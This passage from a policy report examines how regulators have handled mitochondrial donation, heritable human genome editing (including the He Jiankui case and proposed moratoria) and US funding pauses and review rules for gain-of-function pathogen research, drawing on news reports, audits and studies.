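Zhang then tried to sell the treatment more widely. His clinic offered to take women to Guadalajara, Mexico, for about $80,000, according to BioEdge, and his company Darwin Life promoted the technique to older women who wanted to conceive. After the FDA refused his request to run a trial, he had promised not to use the technique in the United States without permission. On 4 August 2017, the agency wrote to him about his continued marketing, according to The Scientist's *FDA Chastises Doctor for Promoting 3-Parent IVF*. The agency also told him that exporting the embryos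 broke the rules, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Three-person IVF as an infertility solution has a long way to go*. Zhang took down the company's website and said he would comply.

BioNews' *Concerns raised over fertility clinics advertising mitochondrial donation* describes a 2026 investigation by the journal *Nature* that found clinics in the Bahamas, the Philippines, Albania and Ukraine advertising mitochondrial donation for infertility. One clinic in Kyiv offered a package from $7,400, according to *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议* (刘, 2026), a Chinese summary of the investigation.

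The evidence that mitochondrial donation helps with infertility is weak. The Greek trial produced six births among 25 participants, and a 2019 study produced one among 30. Neither had a control group, so nobody knows how many of the women would have given birth with ordinary IVF. Macintosh argues that American law denies infertile women an effective treatment, but these results don't establish that it is effective. Her objection to the barrier itself is stronger, because a controlled trial could settle the question and the clause stops American doctors from running one.

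British licensing has not stopped this trade either. UA.News' *Older women offered experimental MRT*, which summarises an investigation by the American health news site STAT, describes a British couple who wanted a second child. Britain allows the treatment only to prevent mitochondrial disease, so they paid an American company tens of thousands of dollars for access to it abroad.

### Australia: a trial before general use

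In 2022 Australia became the second country to legalise mitochondrial donation, under legislation known as Maeve's Law after Maeve Hood, a child with mitochondrial disease. Like Britain, Australia requires a licence and approval for each patient, but its law begins with laboratory research, training and a formal clinical trial, and leaves general use for a later stage.

In 2023 the Australian government awarded A$15 million to a programme led by Monash University in Melbourne. Herbert, who led the laboratory research in Newcastle, now works at Monash. When the British results appeared, Monash University's *The UK report of the first babies born after mitochondrial donation* called them welcome news for the 120,000 Australians who carry disease-causing mutations.

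In 2026, four years after the law passed, regulators and researchers were still preparing the trial, according to UA.News' *New data from the UK raise questions about MRT risks*, which summarises another STAT report. The same report quotes Bert Smeets, a geneticist at Maastricht University, warning that the public may wrongly regard the treatment as completely safe.

### Too slow, too secret, or too far?

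In 2015 Newcastle researchers estimated that mitochondrial donation could benefit about 150 births a year in Britain. By 2025, eight babies had been born there through the procedure. Licensing explains part of the delay. The HFEA's review and the clinic's application took 17 months after the regulations came into force, and families at risk had to wait or risk having an affected child.

Most of the shortfall seems to have other causes. Of the 196 women referred to the Newcastle programme, many withdrew, became pregnant naturally, put off the decision or were not well enough for IVF. Others had their embryos tested instead. The clinic also had to match each patient with an egg donor, and usually froze the patient's eggs until donor eggs were available.

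Requiring approval for each patient is harder to defend. The HFEA granted all 32 applications in the Newcastle papers, so on that evidence the requirement has delayed treatment without screening anyone out. It may still have encouraged the clinic to be selective, and the lack of early refusals is less worrying when one specialist team chooses which patients to put forward. It would make sense to keep individual review while the evidence is so thin, and to replace it with general criteria once doctors have treated many more patients.

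The complaint about secrecy is stronger. The public learned of the first births in May 2023 only because the *Guardian* made a freedom of information request. The HFEA would say only that there had been "fewer than five" births, according to Scientific American's *First U.K. Children Are Born Using DNA from Three 'Parents'* (2023). The HFEA gave no information about the children's health, and the clinic waited another two years to publish its results.

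The clinic wanted other scientists to review the results before publication. It also wanted to protect its patients' privacy, because so few families were involved that even basic details could identify a child. But in the meantime, Australia's parliament legalised the treatment without any British outcomes to consult, and women kept enrolling in Newcastle. The HFEA could have published a short annual statement of pregnancies, births and serious illnesses, with the smallest numbers withheld.

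Critics also question whether the risk is worth taking when egg donation avoids it. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that has long criticised the technique, stresses in *UK Researchers Announce Eight Babies Born Through Three-Person IVF, but Questions Remain* that the mother's mitochondrial DNA can increase again after birth. An independent scientist similarly told Callaway (2025), a reporter for *Nature*, that the treatment does not necessarily guarantee that a child will escape the disease. Frances Flinter, who chairs the HFEA committee that approves patients, replies that these women had no other way to have a healthy child who was genetically theirs. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much a genetic link is worth, which further trials cannot settle.

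The last objection is that mitochondrial donation opens the way to editing the genes in the nucleus. In 2015 Britain did allow a deliberate change that later generations will inherit. The government defined "genetic modification" to cover only nuclear DNA, so the term did not apply, but this did not answer the objection. Some families want the treatment because its effects are inherited. A mother whose daughter has mitochondrial disease told Wellcome, a charity that funds medical research, that the treatment gives children and their children the option of not passing the disease on.

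The British limits have held so far. More than ten years after the vote, clinics may still use mitochondrial donation only to prevent serious mitochondrial disease. The expansion into infertility treatment has happened in countries without comparable controls. Ministers would need a new Act of Parliament to allow nuclear editing, because the 2008 power covers only mitochondrial disease.

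## Heritable genome editing: repeated calls for a moratorium, and the births of 2018

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. Chinese rules already forbade this, and scientists in several countries had been urging restraint since 2015. His experiment shows that a halt can do little to stop someone who is willing to break it in secret.

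Heritable genome editing means altering the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo that is then used to start a pregnancy. Unlike mitochondrial donation, it usually changes genes in the nucleus. Scientists also edit embryos purely for research and destroy them within days, and most rules treat that work separately.

### Editing an embryo and treating a patient

The usual tool, CRISPR-Cas9, dates from 2012. A scientist puts a short guide molecule and an enzyme into a cell. The guide matches the target stretch of DNA, and the enzyme cuts the DNA there. The cell then repairs the cut. If it rejoins the ends, it often loses or gains a few letters of the genetic code, and the gene stops working. If the scientist also supplies a correct copy of the sequence, the cell may use it as a template, but less reliably.

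Doctors already use CRISPR on patients' body cells. In 2023 American regulators approved Casgevy, a treatment for sickle cell disease, and doctors in Philadelphia later corrected a single DNA letter in the liver cells of a baby boy with a dangerous metabolic disorder. These treatments can do serious harm, and a 27-year-old man died in 2022 after an immune reaction to the virus that carried the editing tool into his body. But both the harm and the benefit normally end with the patient. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out that treated patients can still pass the mutation to their children.

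Treating body cells also often costs millions of dollars per patient, because the tool has to reach the right organ. An embryologist could edit an embryo with one injection into one cell. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded the embryo-editing company Preventive, estimated the cost at a few thousand dollars. Ideally, every cell in the child's body would carry the correction, including the cells that become eggs or sperm, but every cell could also carry a mistake.

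The enzyme may mistakenly cut DNA at a site that resembles the target, called an off-target change, or it may damage the target itself. In 2020 Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University used CRISPR on embryos with a mutation that causes blindness. According to *New Embryo Editing Technique Takes Us a Step Closer to Designing Babies* (Brown, 2026), the embryos repaired the gene properly only about half the time. In the other cases, long stretches of DNA or the entire chromosome disappeared.

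A third hazard is mosaicism, in which only some of the embryo's cells carry the edit. It is hard to detect because a clinic can remove only a few cells for testing without harming the embryo. If one cell in ten were unedited and the cells were randomly mixed, a sample of five would miss the unedited cells about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵).

Newer tools cause less damage. In June 2026 Egli's team reported using base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, on early embryos. The team targeted a gene that regulates cholesterol and the genes that control fetal haemoglobin production. Brown writes that the method avoided the large losses seen in 2020, but many of the embryos were mosaics. Other scientists had not yet reviewed the study, and Egli said the technique was not about to enter clinics.

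Few couples would need heritable genome editing. If one parent carries a single copy of a dominant disease mutation, about half of the couple's embryos will be free of it, and a clinic can test them and transfer a healthy one. If both parents are healthy carriers of a recessive disease, three-quarters of their embryos will be unaffected. Couples whose embryos would all be affected are rare; one example is a couple who both have the same recessive disease. The Stanford law professor Hank Greely calls the people who would benefit "a fraction of a fraction of a fraction" (translated from TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*).

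However, IVF often yields few embryos. If a couple has three, there is a one-in-eight chance that all three carry a dominant mutation that one parent has. TecnoAndroid describes a Californian couple, one of whom carries the mutation for a degenerative nerve disease. Three rounds of IVF gave them eight embryos with normal chromosomes, but only three were free of the mutation, and they want three or four children. Editing could correct the mutation in the other five, although another round of IVF might also give them enough healthy embryos, at much lower risk.

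### The rules before 2018

The main international rule on heritable genome editing is Article 13 of the Council of Europe's 1997 Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, usually called the Oviedo Convention. It allows doctors to modify a person's genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if they do not aim to change the genome of any descendants. *Human Germline Interventions* (Hildt, 2016) cites the article as an example of the broad consensus in Western countries against heritable changes. The treaty binds only countries that have ratified it. Britain and Germany never signed it and relied on their own embryo laws to forbid the practice. China and the United States have not joined it either.

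Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, surveyed the policies of 106 countries and found relevant documents in 96. Across those 96, they found that governments treat genome editing for pregnancy markedly differently from genome editing in laboratory research.

| Policy on edited embryos | Starting a pregnancy | Laboratory research |
|---|---|---|
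| Explicitly permitted | 0 | 11 |
| Prohibited | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibited with exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| No clear policy | 21 | 62 |

Two of the four authors worked at the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing. In *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*, the center's director argued that a global treaty could be achievable because so many countries agree.

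That is too optimistic, because the survey counted guidelines and professional codes as well as laws. China was one of the 70 countries with a prohibition, but it had no specific criminal penalty until after the births. Japan had no penalty for transferring an edited embryo until it passed a new law in 2026.

### The calls of 2015

In March 2015, rumours that Chinese scientists had edited human embryos prompted two public appeals. In *Nature*, Edward Lanphier, who ran the gene-therapy company Sangamo BioSciences, and several colleagues asked scientists to stop editing human embryos, even for research. A week later in *Science*, a group that included Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing, asked scientists to hold off on trying to produce genome-edited babies while discussion continued, but did not object to laboratory work. The group also included Paul Berg and David Baltimore,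 who had signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA.

In April Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou confirmed the rumours by publishing an attempt to repair the gene behind beta-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, in discarded embryos that could not have developed into babies. Only 4 of the 54 embryos examined carried the intended change, and those were mosaics, with the change in only some of their cells. Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, recount that *Nature* and *Science* had turned the paper down and that many Western scientists condemned the work. George Daley, a Harvard stem cell biologist, pointed out that Huang had kept to the 14-day limit on embryo research.

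The American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit in Washington that December. Its organising committee supported research on embryos under proper oversight. It said that proceeding to births would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and society broadly agreed that the proposed use was appropriate.

The committee did not ask for a moratorium or a ban, and it assigned no one to decide when scientists and society had met the conditions. Other groups soon began to describe what an acceptable use might look like. The American academies concluded in 2017 that trials might one day be permissible for serious diseases under strict oversight, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics reached a broadly similar view in July 2018. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* (Brokowski, 2018) reviewed 61 nonbinding ethics statements from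 a period of about three years.

### The He Jiankui case

He Jiankui was a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, with no medical licence. In 2017 he began recruiting couples through an AIDS support group, choosing those in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. Chinese rules normally kept men with HIV from using IVF, so these couples had few other ways to get fertility treatment.

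He Jiankui edited the twins' embryos to disable *CCR5*, the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. Some people inherit a natural version of the gene with 32 DNA letters missing, and those with two copies of it are highly resistant to infection. His edits did not reproduce this version. Nana had changes in both copies of the gene, but Lulu kept one normal copy and so probably gained no protection. His data also suggested mosaicism, in which cells of the same embryo carry different edits, though he had tried to rule this out by testing three to five cells from each embryo.

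The experiment offered the twins very little in return for these risks, because clinics can already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm before fertilisation. The consent form described the project as the development of an AIDS vaccine, and couples who withdrew after treatment began could be required to repay its costs.

Some people outside He Jiankui's team knew about the experiment. Michael Deem, his former doctoral supervisor at Rice University in Texas, was present when participants gave their consent. He Jiankui had also confided in scientists at Stanford University, which later investigated three members of its faculty and concluded that they had not taken part. The public learned of the experiment on 25 November 2018, when Antonio Regalado of *MIT Technology Review* reported on an entry he had found in China's register of clinical trials. He Jiankui had registered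 the trial only that month, after the twins were born.

He Jiankui quickly posted videos announcing the births. Three days later, he spoke at the second international summit on genome editing, in Hong Kong, and disclosed another pregnancy, which led to the birth of a third child in 2019. The summit's organisers called the experiment irresponsible, but they also wrote in their closing statement that it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials.

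Chinese authorities suspended his research the next day. Administrative rules and ethical guidelines from 2001 and 2003 forbade the genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction, but Zou and colleagues explain that breaking the 2003 guidelines carried no specific charge or sentence. Prosecutors therefore relied on an article of the criminal code that punishes practising medicine without a licence.

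In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. Two collaborators received shorter sentences. The court found that the defendants had forged ethical approval, sent other people to medical examinations in the parents' place, and misled doctors into transferring the edited embryos.

China then filled the gap in its law. A new article in the Civil Code of 2020 requires research on human genes and embryos to follow the law and not to endanger health or offend morality. In December 2020 the legislature made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with a maximum sentence of seven years. China later set up a national ethics committee, whose 2024 guidelines forbid clinical research until scientists have resolved the safety questions and society broadly agrees. These conditions are close to those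 of 2015, but criminal law now backs them. Zou and colleagues still see weaknesses, because several agencies share responsibility and local ethics committees often lack training.

### Would a formal moratorium have stopped him?

An international moratorium alone probably would not have prevented the births of 2018, because He Jiankui was already willing to break the rules. He forged the approval for his experiment, which he would have had no reason to do unless he knew it was forbidden.

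A criminal law might have had more effect, because a scientist who hopes for public honour has less reason to proceed if announcing his success means confessing to a serious crime. The court concluded that He Jiankui wanted fame and profit, and in his application for ethical approval he had predicted an achievement that would surpass IVF, whose inventor won a Nobel Prize. He was not wildly mistaken to expect acclaim, since the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, at first reported a historic breakthrough.

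A clearer rule might also have influenced the people He Jiankui told about his plan. Those who had doubts in 2018 had to decide for themselves whether the plan was unlawful or merely unwise, and they had no international body to report it to. A declared moratorium and a place to report breaches would have given them a better reason to speak up before the pregnancy began.

Inspection would have been even more useful. In Britain he would have needed a clinic licensed by the HFEA itself, so a forged hospital certificate would not have been enough. A determined scientist could still deceive a licensed clinic, but he would have to hide the editing from staff and inspectors who know what the licence allows.

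Nobody has publicly reported another birth from an edited embryo since 2019. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov wanted to edit a gene that causes deafness, but Zou and colleagues note that he did not proceed because he lacked official approval. National controls can therefore stop a scientist who seeks approval first, but they are much weaker against one who doesn't.

### A fixed halt or a defined route

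In March 2019 Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis, Emmanuelle Charpentier and 15 other scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a global moratorium. Each government would declare that it would allow no births from edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Laboratory research could continue.

After that period, a country could approve a particular use, but it would first have to announce its intention and take part in international discussion for a further period, perhaps two years. It would also have to conclude that the use was justified and that its citizens broadly supported it. Other countries could keep their bans. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, strongly backed the plan, according to BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline*.

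Opponents of a moratorium, including some of the summit organisers, preferred to specify the evidence that scientists would need before a first trial. They worried that politicians would readily declare a moratorium and then find it hard to lift, and the American budget clause that blocks mitochondrial donation supports this fear. Specifying the evidence would also help researchers decide which experiments to do next. Supporters of the moratorium answered that by setting these requirements, scientists would be assuming that society wanted heritable genome editing.

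The two plans are closer than this dispute makes them seem, since neither would have allowed a birth in 2019 and both envisaged approvals later. They differ mainly in who decides first. Lander and his colleagues wanted a public decision in each country before anyone proceeded, whereas a technical route begins with experts deciding whether the method is good enough.

The American academies and Britain's Royal Society set out such a route in September 2020, in the report *Heritable Human Genome Editing*. Their commission, with members from ten countries, concluded that nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists could reliably make precise changes without unwanted ones. It recommended limiting the first uses to serious diseases caused by a single gene. Doctors should change the harmful version of the gene only to one that is common in the population, and should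 offer the treatment only to couples with little or no chance of having a healthy child who is genetically theirs. These would include couples with no more than a quarter of their embryos unaffected who had already tried embryo testing without success.

The commission left each country to decide whether to allow any use, and proposed an international panel to assess the science as it developed. In *Reactions to the National Academies/Royal Society Report on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, some three dozen experts raised many objections, including to what the commission had left out. The commission's technical standards were still useful because they turned the vague safety condition of 2015 into something a regulator could test, though the commission could not provide a similar test for society's agreement.

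The World Health Organization (WHO) responded more directly to the failures of 2018. Soon after the births, it set up an 18-member committee, which published a framework for governing all human genome editing in July 2021. The committee recommended an international registry of clinical trials, with checks that an ethics committee had approved each trial, and a confidential channel for reporting illegal, unregistered or unsafe work.

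Such a channel could have helped the people who knew about He Jiankui's plan. He registered his trial after the birth, so a registry would help only if clinics and journals refused to deal with unregistered trials. The WHO cannot inspect a laboratory or punish anyone, so both measures depend on national governments.

In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted", which implies that it might be permitted later. But in 2023 the organisers of the third international summit, in London, concluded that heritable editing remained unacceptable for the time being.

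### The ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025

The next call came from people who develop genetic treatments. After scientists, ethicists, executives, religious leaders and patients met in Washington in March 2025, three organisations proposed a ten-year international moratorium: the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy, and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, a trade association. The proposal appeared in the journal *Cytotherapy* on 21 May, according to Fierce Biotech's *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year suspension of heritable human genome editing*.

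The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) summarises the argument that heritable editing is unsafe, lacks a compelling medical need and raises ethical questions that society has not settled. The organisations wanted countries to strengthen their bans. They also proposed denying funding and academic rewards to scientists who do unsanctioned work, and restricting their access to equipment and materials. These proposals go further than the 2015 appeals because journals, funders or suppliers could apply some of them without waiting for a government. However, the statement has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out.

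The organisations have an interest in the outcome because their members develop treatments for body cells. A scandal over an edited baby could damage public trust in those treatments and invite stricter rules, and cheap embryo editing might eventually compete with them. The mosaic embryos of 2026 nonetheless support the organisations' safety concerns. Their claim that there is no compelling medical need is harder to accept in the case of the few couples whose embryos would all inherit a disease.

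It is also unclear when the halt would end. A ten-year halt would end in 2035, but Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, argue that it should last at least that long, and until strong ethical, legal and international rules exist. Hunt is the Alliance's chief executive. Under their proposal, the halt would continue past 2035 unless governments had put those rules in place, and nobody has been assigned to judge whether they have.

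### Companies with private money

By late 2025, at least three American start-ups were considering editing embryos for use in pregnancy. The three societies repeated their call that November, citing commercial efforts to make the practice seem normal.

Preventive, based in San Francisco, has raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026). Manhattan Genomics, named after the wartime atomic bomb project, closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. One of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics in New York. The third company was Bootstrap Bio.

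Origin has not tried to create a pregnancy. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy* (2026) describes a laboratory where scientists extract stem cells from donated embryos and test which editing tools can correct their mutations. This work is legal when privately funded. Tie hopes the results will persuade Congress to drop the budget clause that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials. She has also called for public funding and a route to approval.

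Companies could also offer the procedure in countries with laxer laws, and Undark reports concern that some will. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Alta Charo, a specialist in law and bioethics who signed the 2015 *Science* article, told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism". Her fear has a precedent, since American clinics and patients have already gone overseas for mitochondrial donation.

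Some scientists distrust the companies even though they think editing might one day be justified. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at London's Francis Crick Institute who chaired He Jiankui's session in Hong Kong, told NPR that Origin was giving people false hope and might make a mistake that set the field back. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, suspects the real aim is to improve babies. Tie denies this and says Origin aims only to prevent disease.

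Suspicion of the wider movement has some basis. Undark describes a meeting of about 100 people in Berkeley in June 2025, some of whom openly wanted to engineer smarter, stronger children. Brown thinks fears of designer babies are overblown, because intelligence and athletic ability depend on many genes acting together. She is right that nobody can produce such traits with a few edits, but a company could still sell attempts to do so, which would put the child at risk.

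Private funding can also make it hard to tell patients from promoters. NPR interviewed Nicole and Asaf Ezra, who have struggled to have a child free of the inherited bowel condition that led surgeons to remove most of Nicole's large intestine when she was 13. They donated three affected embryos to Origin and invested in the company. Their wish for a healthy child is easy to understand, but a regulator judging a future trial would want advice from people without a financial stake in it.

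### New laws and a withdrawn guideline

Japan's parliament voted on 17 July 2026 to make it a crime to transfer edited embryos, eggs or sperm into a person's body. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026) describes the law as a measure to prevent the birth of children with traits chosen by their parents. The ban and its penalties take effect on 24 July 2027, according to UA.News. Scientists may still edit embryos in the laboratory, but the law now requires ministerial supervision.

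South Africa's 2024 research ethics guidelines included a section on heritable editing that Zou and colleagues considered more encouraging than other countries' policies. The National Health Research Ethics Council withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected and asked for wider consultation. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that the consultation began with a national meeting in Pretoria in October 2026, where participants discussed whether heritable editing could ever be acceptable and with what safeguards.

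Tsutomu Sawai, a professor at Hiroshima University, welcomed the Japanese law but warned that people might travel to countries with weaker rules for the procedure. In October 2026, the American bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called in the medical journal *JAMA* for international standards with credible oversight, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026). The Oviedo Convention is still the only binding treaty on the subject, and its ban applies to the American companies only if they work in a country that has ratified it.

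## Research that makes pathogens more dangerous: a pause, a review board and a second pause

The US government has twice stopped paying for experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous, first from October 2014 to December 2017 and again since May 2025. In between, a panel in the health department was assigned to review such experiments case by case, but by January 2023 only three proposals had reached it. Influenza researchers had also voluntarily paused some of their own work in 2012.

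Gain-of-function research alters an organism's genes to give it a new or stronger trait. Most of it, such as engineering bacteria to make human insulin, is harmless. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, uses "gain-of-function research of concern" in its report *High Risk Research* (2026) for research that could make a microbe more likely to sicken or kill people.

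Governments fund this research because viruses also change in nature. If scientists know which changes would let an animal virus spread between people, health officials can watch for them and prepare vaccines. But an infected laboratory worker could carry an altered virus outside, or somebody could steal it or recreate it from a published paper. If that virus spread easily between people, it could cause a pandemic.

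### Sixty days that became a year

In late 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, were preparing to publish studies of H5N1 bird flu. Both teams had altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the journals to leave out the details.

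On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced that they would stop trying to make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They planned to pause for 60 days to give governments time to discuss the risks, but the pause lasted a year because governments took longer to decide on their rules. In January 2013 the researchers declared it over, except in countries that had not settled the conditions for the work. Scientists with American grants had to wait another month for new funding criteria. By then the advisory board had reversed its advice, and both journals had published the studies in full.

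The scientists who called the 1974 recombinant DNA halt were mostly postponing experiments that nobody had done. Fouchier and Kawaoka had already finished their experiments when the 2012 pause began, so it delayed only the follow-up work.

### The funding pause of 2014

Two laboratory lapses in the summer of 2014 revived the dispute, as GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) recounts. In June, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they believed were dead, and many workers may have been exposed. In July, researchers at the Food and Drug Administration found forgotten vials of live smallpox virus in a cold room. Both cases showed that skilled people in well-funded laboratories make mistakes, although neither involved an altered pathogen.

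On 17 October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. (SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses.) The White House also asked scientists who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily.

The pause at first affected 21 projects. NIH later let 10 continue, after deciding that they fell outside the definition or were urgent for public health. Eight influenza projects and three on MERS remained on hold. The original definition was probably too broad, since NIH released almost half the projects, but the exemptions worked as intended.

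During the pause, the government commissioned a study of the risks and benefits from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm. The final report, published in 2016, was about 1,000 pages long. It found that only a small share of the experiments would create a virus riskier than those already in nature. But it mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones. It did not estimate the overall chance that a laboratory would start a pandemic, because records of accidents and human error were too poor.

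Others had attempted that estimate and reached very different answers. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby calculated that a year of such work in one high-containment laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic. They put the expected toll from that year of work at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. Fouchier objected that they had used accident rates from ordinary laboratories and ignored the extra precautions in his own. He calculated that the world could expect such a pandemic only once in billions of years.

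Such a wide gap makes the decision model in the first section hard to use. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures would justify almost any delay, while Fouchier's would justify none. Three years of study did not resolve this disagreement but did narrow the class of experiments in dispute. In May 2016 the advisory board recommended extra oversight only for work that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent.

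### How the review of 2017 worked

NIH ended the pause on 19 December 2017, when the health department adopted a review framework based on that advice. Scientists applied for grants as usual, and outside experts judged each proposal's scientific merit. If the funding agency wanted to support a proposal, its staff had to decide whether the work was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". If so, they referred it to the department.

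The framework defines a potential pandemic pathogen as one that would probably spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. It is "enhanced" if someone has made it more transmissible or more virulent. Strains found in nature do not count as enhanced, however dangerous they are.

A panel of officials with expertise in fields such as science, security, law and ethics then applied eight criteria:

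- Independent experts consider the research scientifically sound.
- The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
- The potential benefits justify the risks.
- No safer method would answer the same question equally well.
- The scientists and their institution can do the work safely and respond quickly to an accident.
- The scientists are likely to share the results responsibly.
- The terms of the grant allow continuing oversight.
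- The research is ethically justifiable.

The panel could recommend approval, approval with changes or refusal, but the funding agency made the final decision. Under the third criterion, the panel had to weigh each project's risks against its benefits, although experts had been unable to agree on that balance for such research in general.

The department had reviewed only three proposals by January 2023, all from NIH, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. Two of them led to grants for work that would make a pathogen more transmissible. The department did not announce its approval of the first two projects, from Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories, and the public learned of it from a journalist at *Science* in 2019.

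Three proposals in five years could mean that hardly anyone wanted to do such research or that agency staff were failing to refer it, and the auditors could not rule out the second explanation. GAO found that the department had never set a standard for "reasonably anticipated", so staff could interpret it as they liked and the department could not know whether it was seeing every relevant proposal. The federal advisory board also thought that NIH referred too few projects, according to *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, by U.S. Right to Know, which campaigns on the issue. Fera (2023), in *GAO Finds Gaps in Framework for Pathogen Research*, reports that the department's inspector general called for better NIH oversight in the same month. By December 2025 the department had still not carried out the auditors' recommendations to define its terms and explain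 its reviews to the public.

The best-known decision about whether to refer research for review concerned experiments on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, China. NIH had funded them through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York charity, and NIH staff decided by themselves that the work fell outside both the 2014 pause and the 2017 review, and so did not need to be examined by anyone else. The viruses used were only distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19, so these particular experiments do not explain the pandemic.

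### The policy of 2024 and the order of May 2025

The White House published a replacement on 6 May 2024. It covered a broader range of experiments than the old rules, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), and combined the separate policies on gain-of-function research and on research that could help make weapons. Scientists would first check their own projects against the rules, a committee at their institution would confirm the result, and the riskiest work would still go to a government department for review. The Dispatch welcomed the policy as the product of more than four years' work.

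Institutions had a year to prepare for the policy. In January 2025 the new Trump administration put under review federal rules that had not yet taken effect, including this one. On 5 May, the day before the policy was due to start, Trump signed an executive order in which he directed agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. Two days later, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), NIH announced that it would not consider new grants for such work. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older rules still applied in the meantime.

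The 120-day deadline passed on 2 September 2025 without a new policy. By then NIH had suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Liu. The replacement policy came out in July 2026, more than ten months late.

United States Government (2026) turned part of the pause into a ban with no end date. The policy prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could do serious harm to society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The ban also covers mirror organisms. Purely computational research, including software that designs new organisms, generally remains permitted.

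A project that only might produce one of these outcomes cannot go ahead until a new review body advises that it would not amount to the banned research. Funding agencies had 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to set up the body. The policy sets the deadline for their detailed guidance at 180 days in one place and 120 in another. NIH adopted the shorter period, which ended on 17 November.

The suspended projects cannot resume until both the guidance and the review body exist. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the suspension will then end and the flagged projects can go through the new process. A week after the November deadline, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for its researchers, still listed the policy under future changes and mentioned no NIH guidance. This suggests the guidance was late, though the list may have been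 out of date. By then the second pause had lasted about 18 months, and scientists could do nothing to end it because that depended on officials finishing their paperwork.

### Deciding which experiments count

Each rule has had to draw a line around the dangerous experiments, and the line has moved.

| Rule | What it covered | Projects affected |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause, 2012 | Making H5N1 spread more easily between mammals | No public count |
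| Funding pause, 2014 | Making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or harmful | 21, of which NIH released 10 |
| Review framework, 2017 | Making or using enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic | 3 proposals by January 2023 |
| Executive order, 2025 | Seven kinds of change to any biological agent, if society could suffer serious harm | 40 |

A list of named viruses is easy to follow but misses anything new. Before 2020, no list could have included the virus that causes COVID-19. A definition based on outcomes avoids this gap but requires scientists to predict their results. The 2026 policy applies when experts would see a "non-trivial likelihood" of a listed outcome, and it gives no figure for that likelihood.

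Tuberculosis shows how broad such a definition can be. The disease kills more than a million people a year, and scientists need to study how the bacterium becomes resistant to drugs, which is one of the seven outcomes. But tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so an escaped laboratory strain would be very unlikely to start a sudden pandemic. 刘 adds that NIH also halted some antibody research with no direct connection to pathogens.

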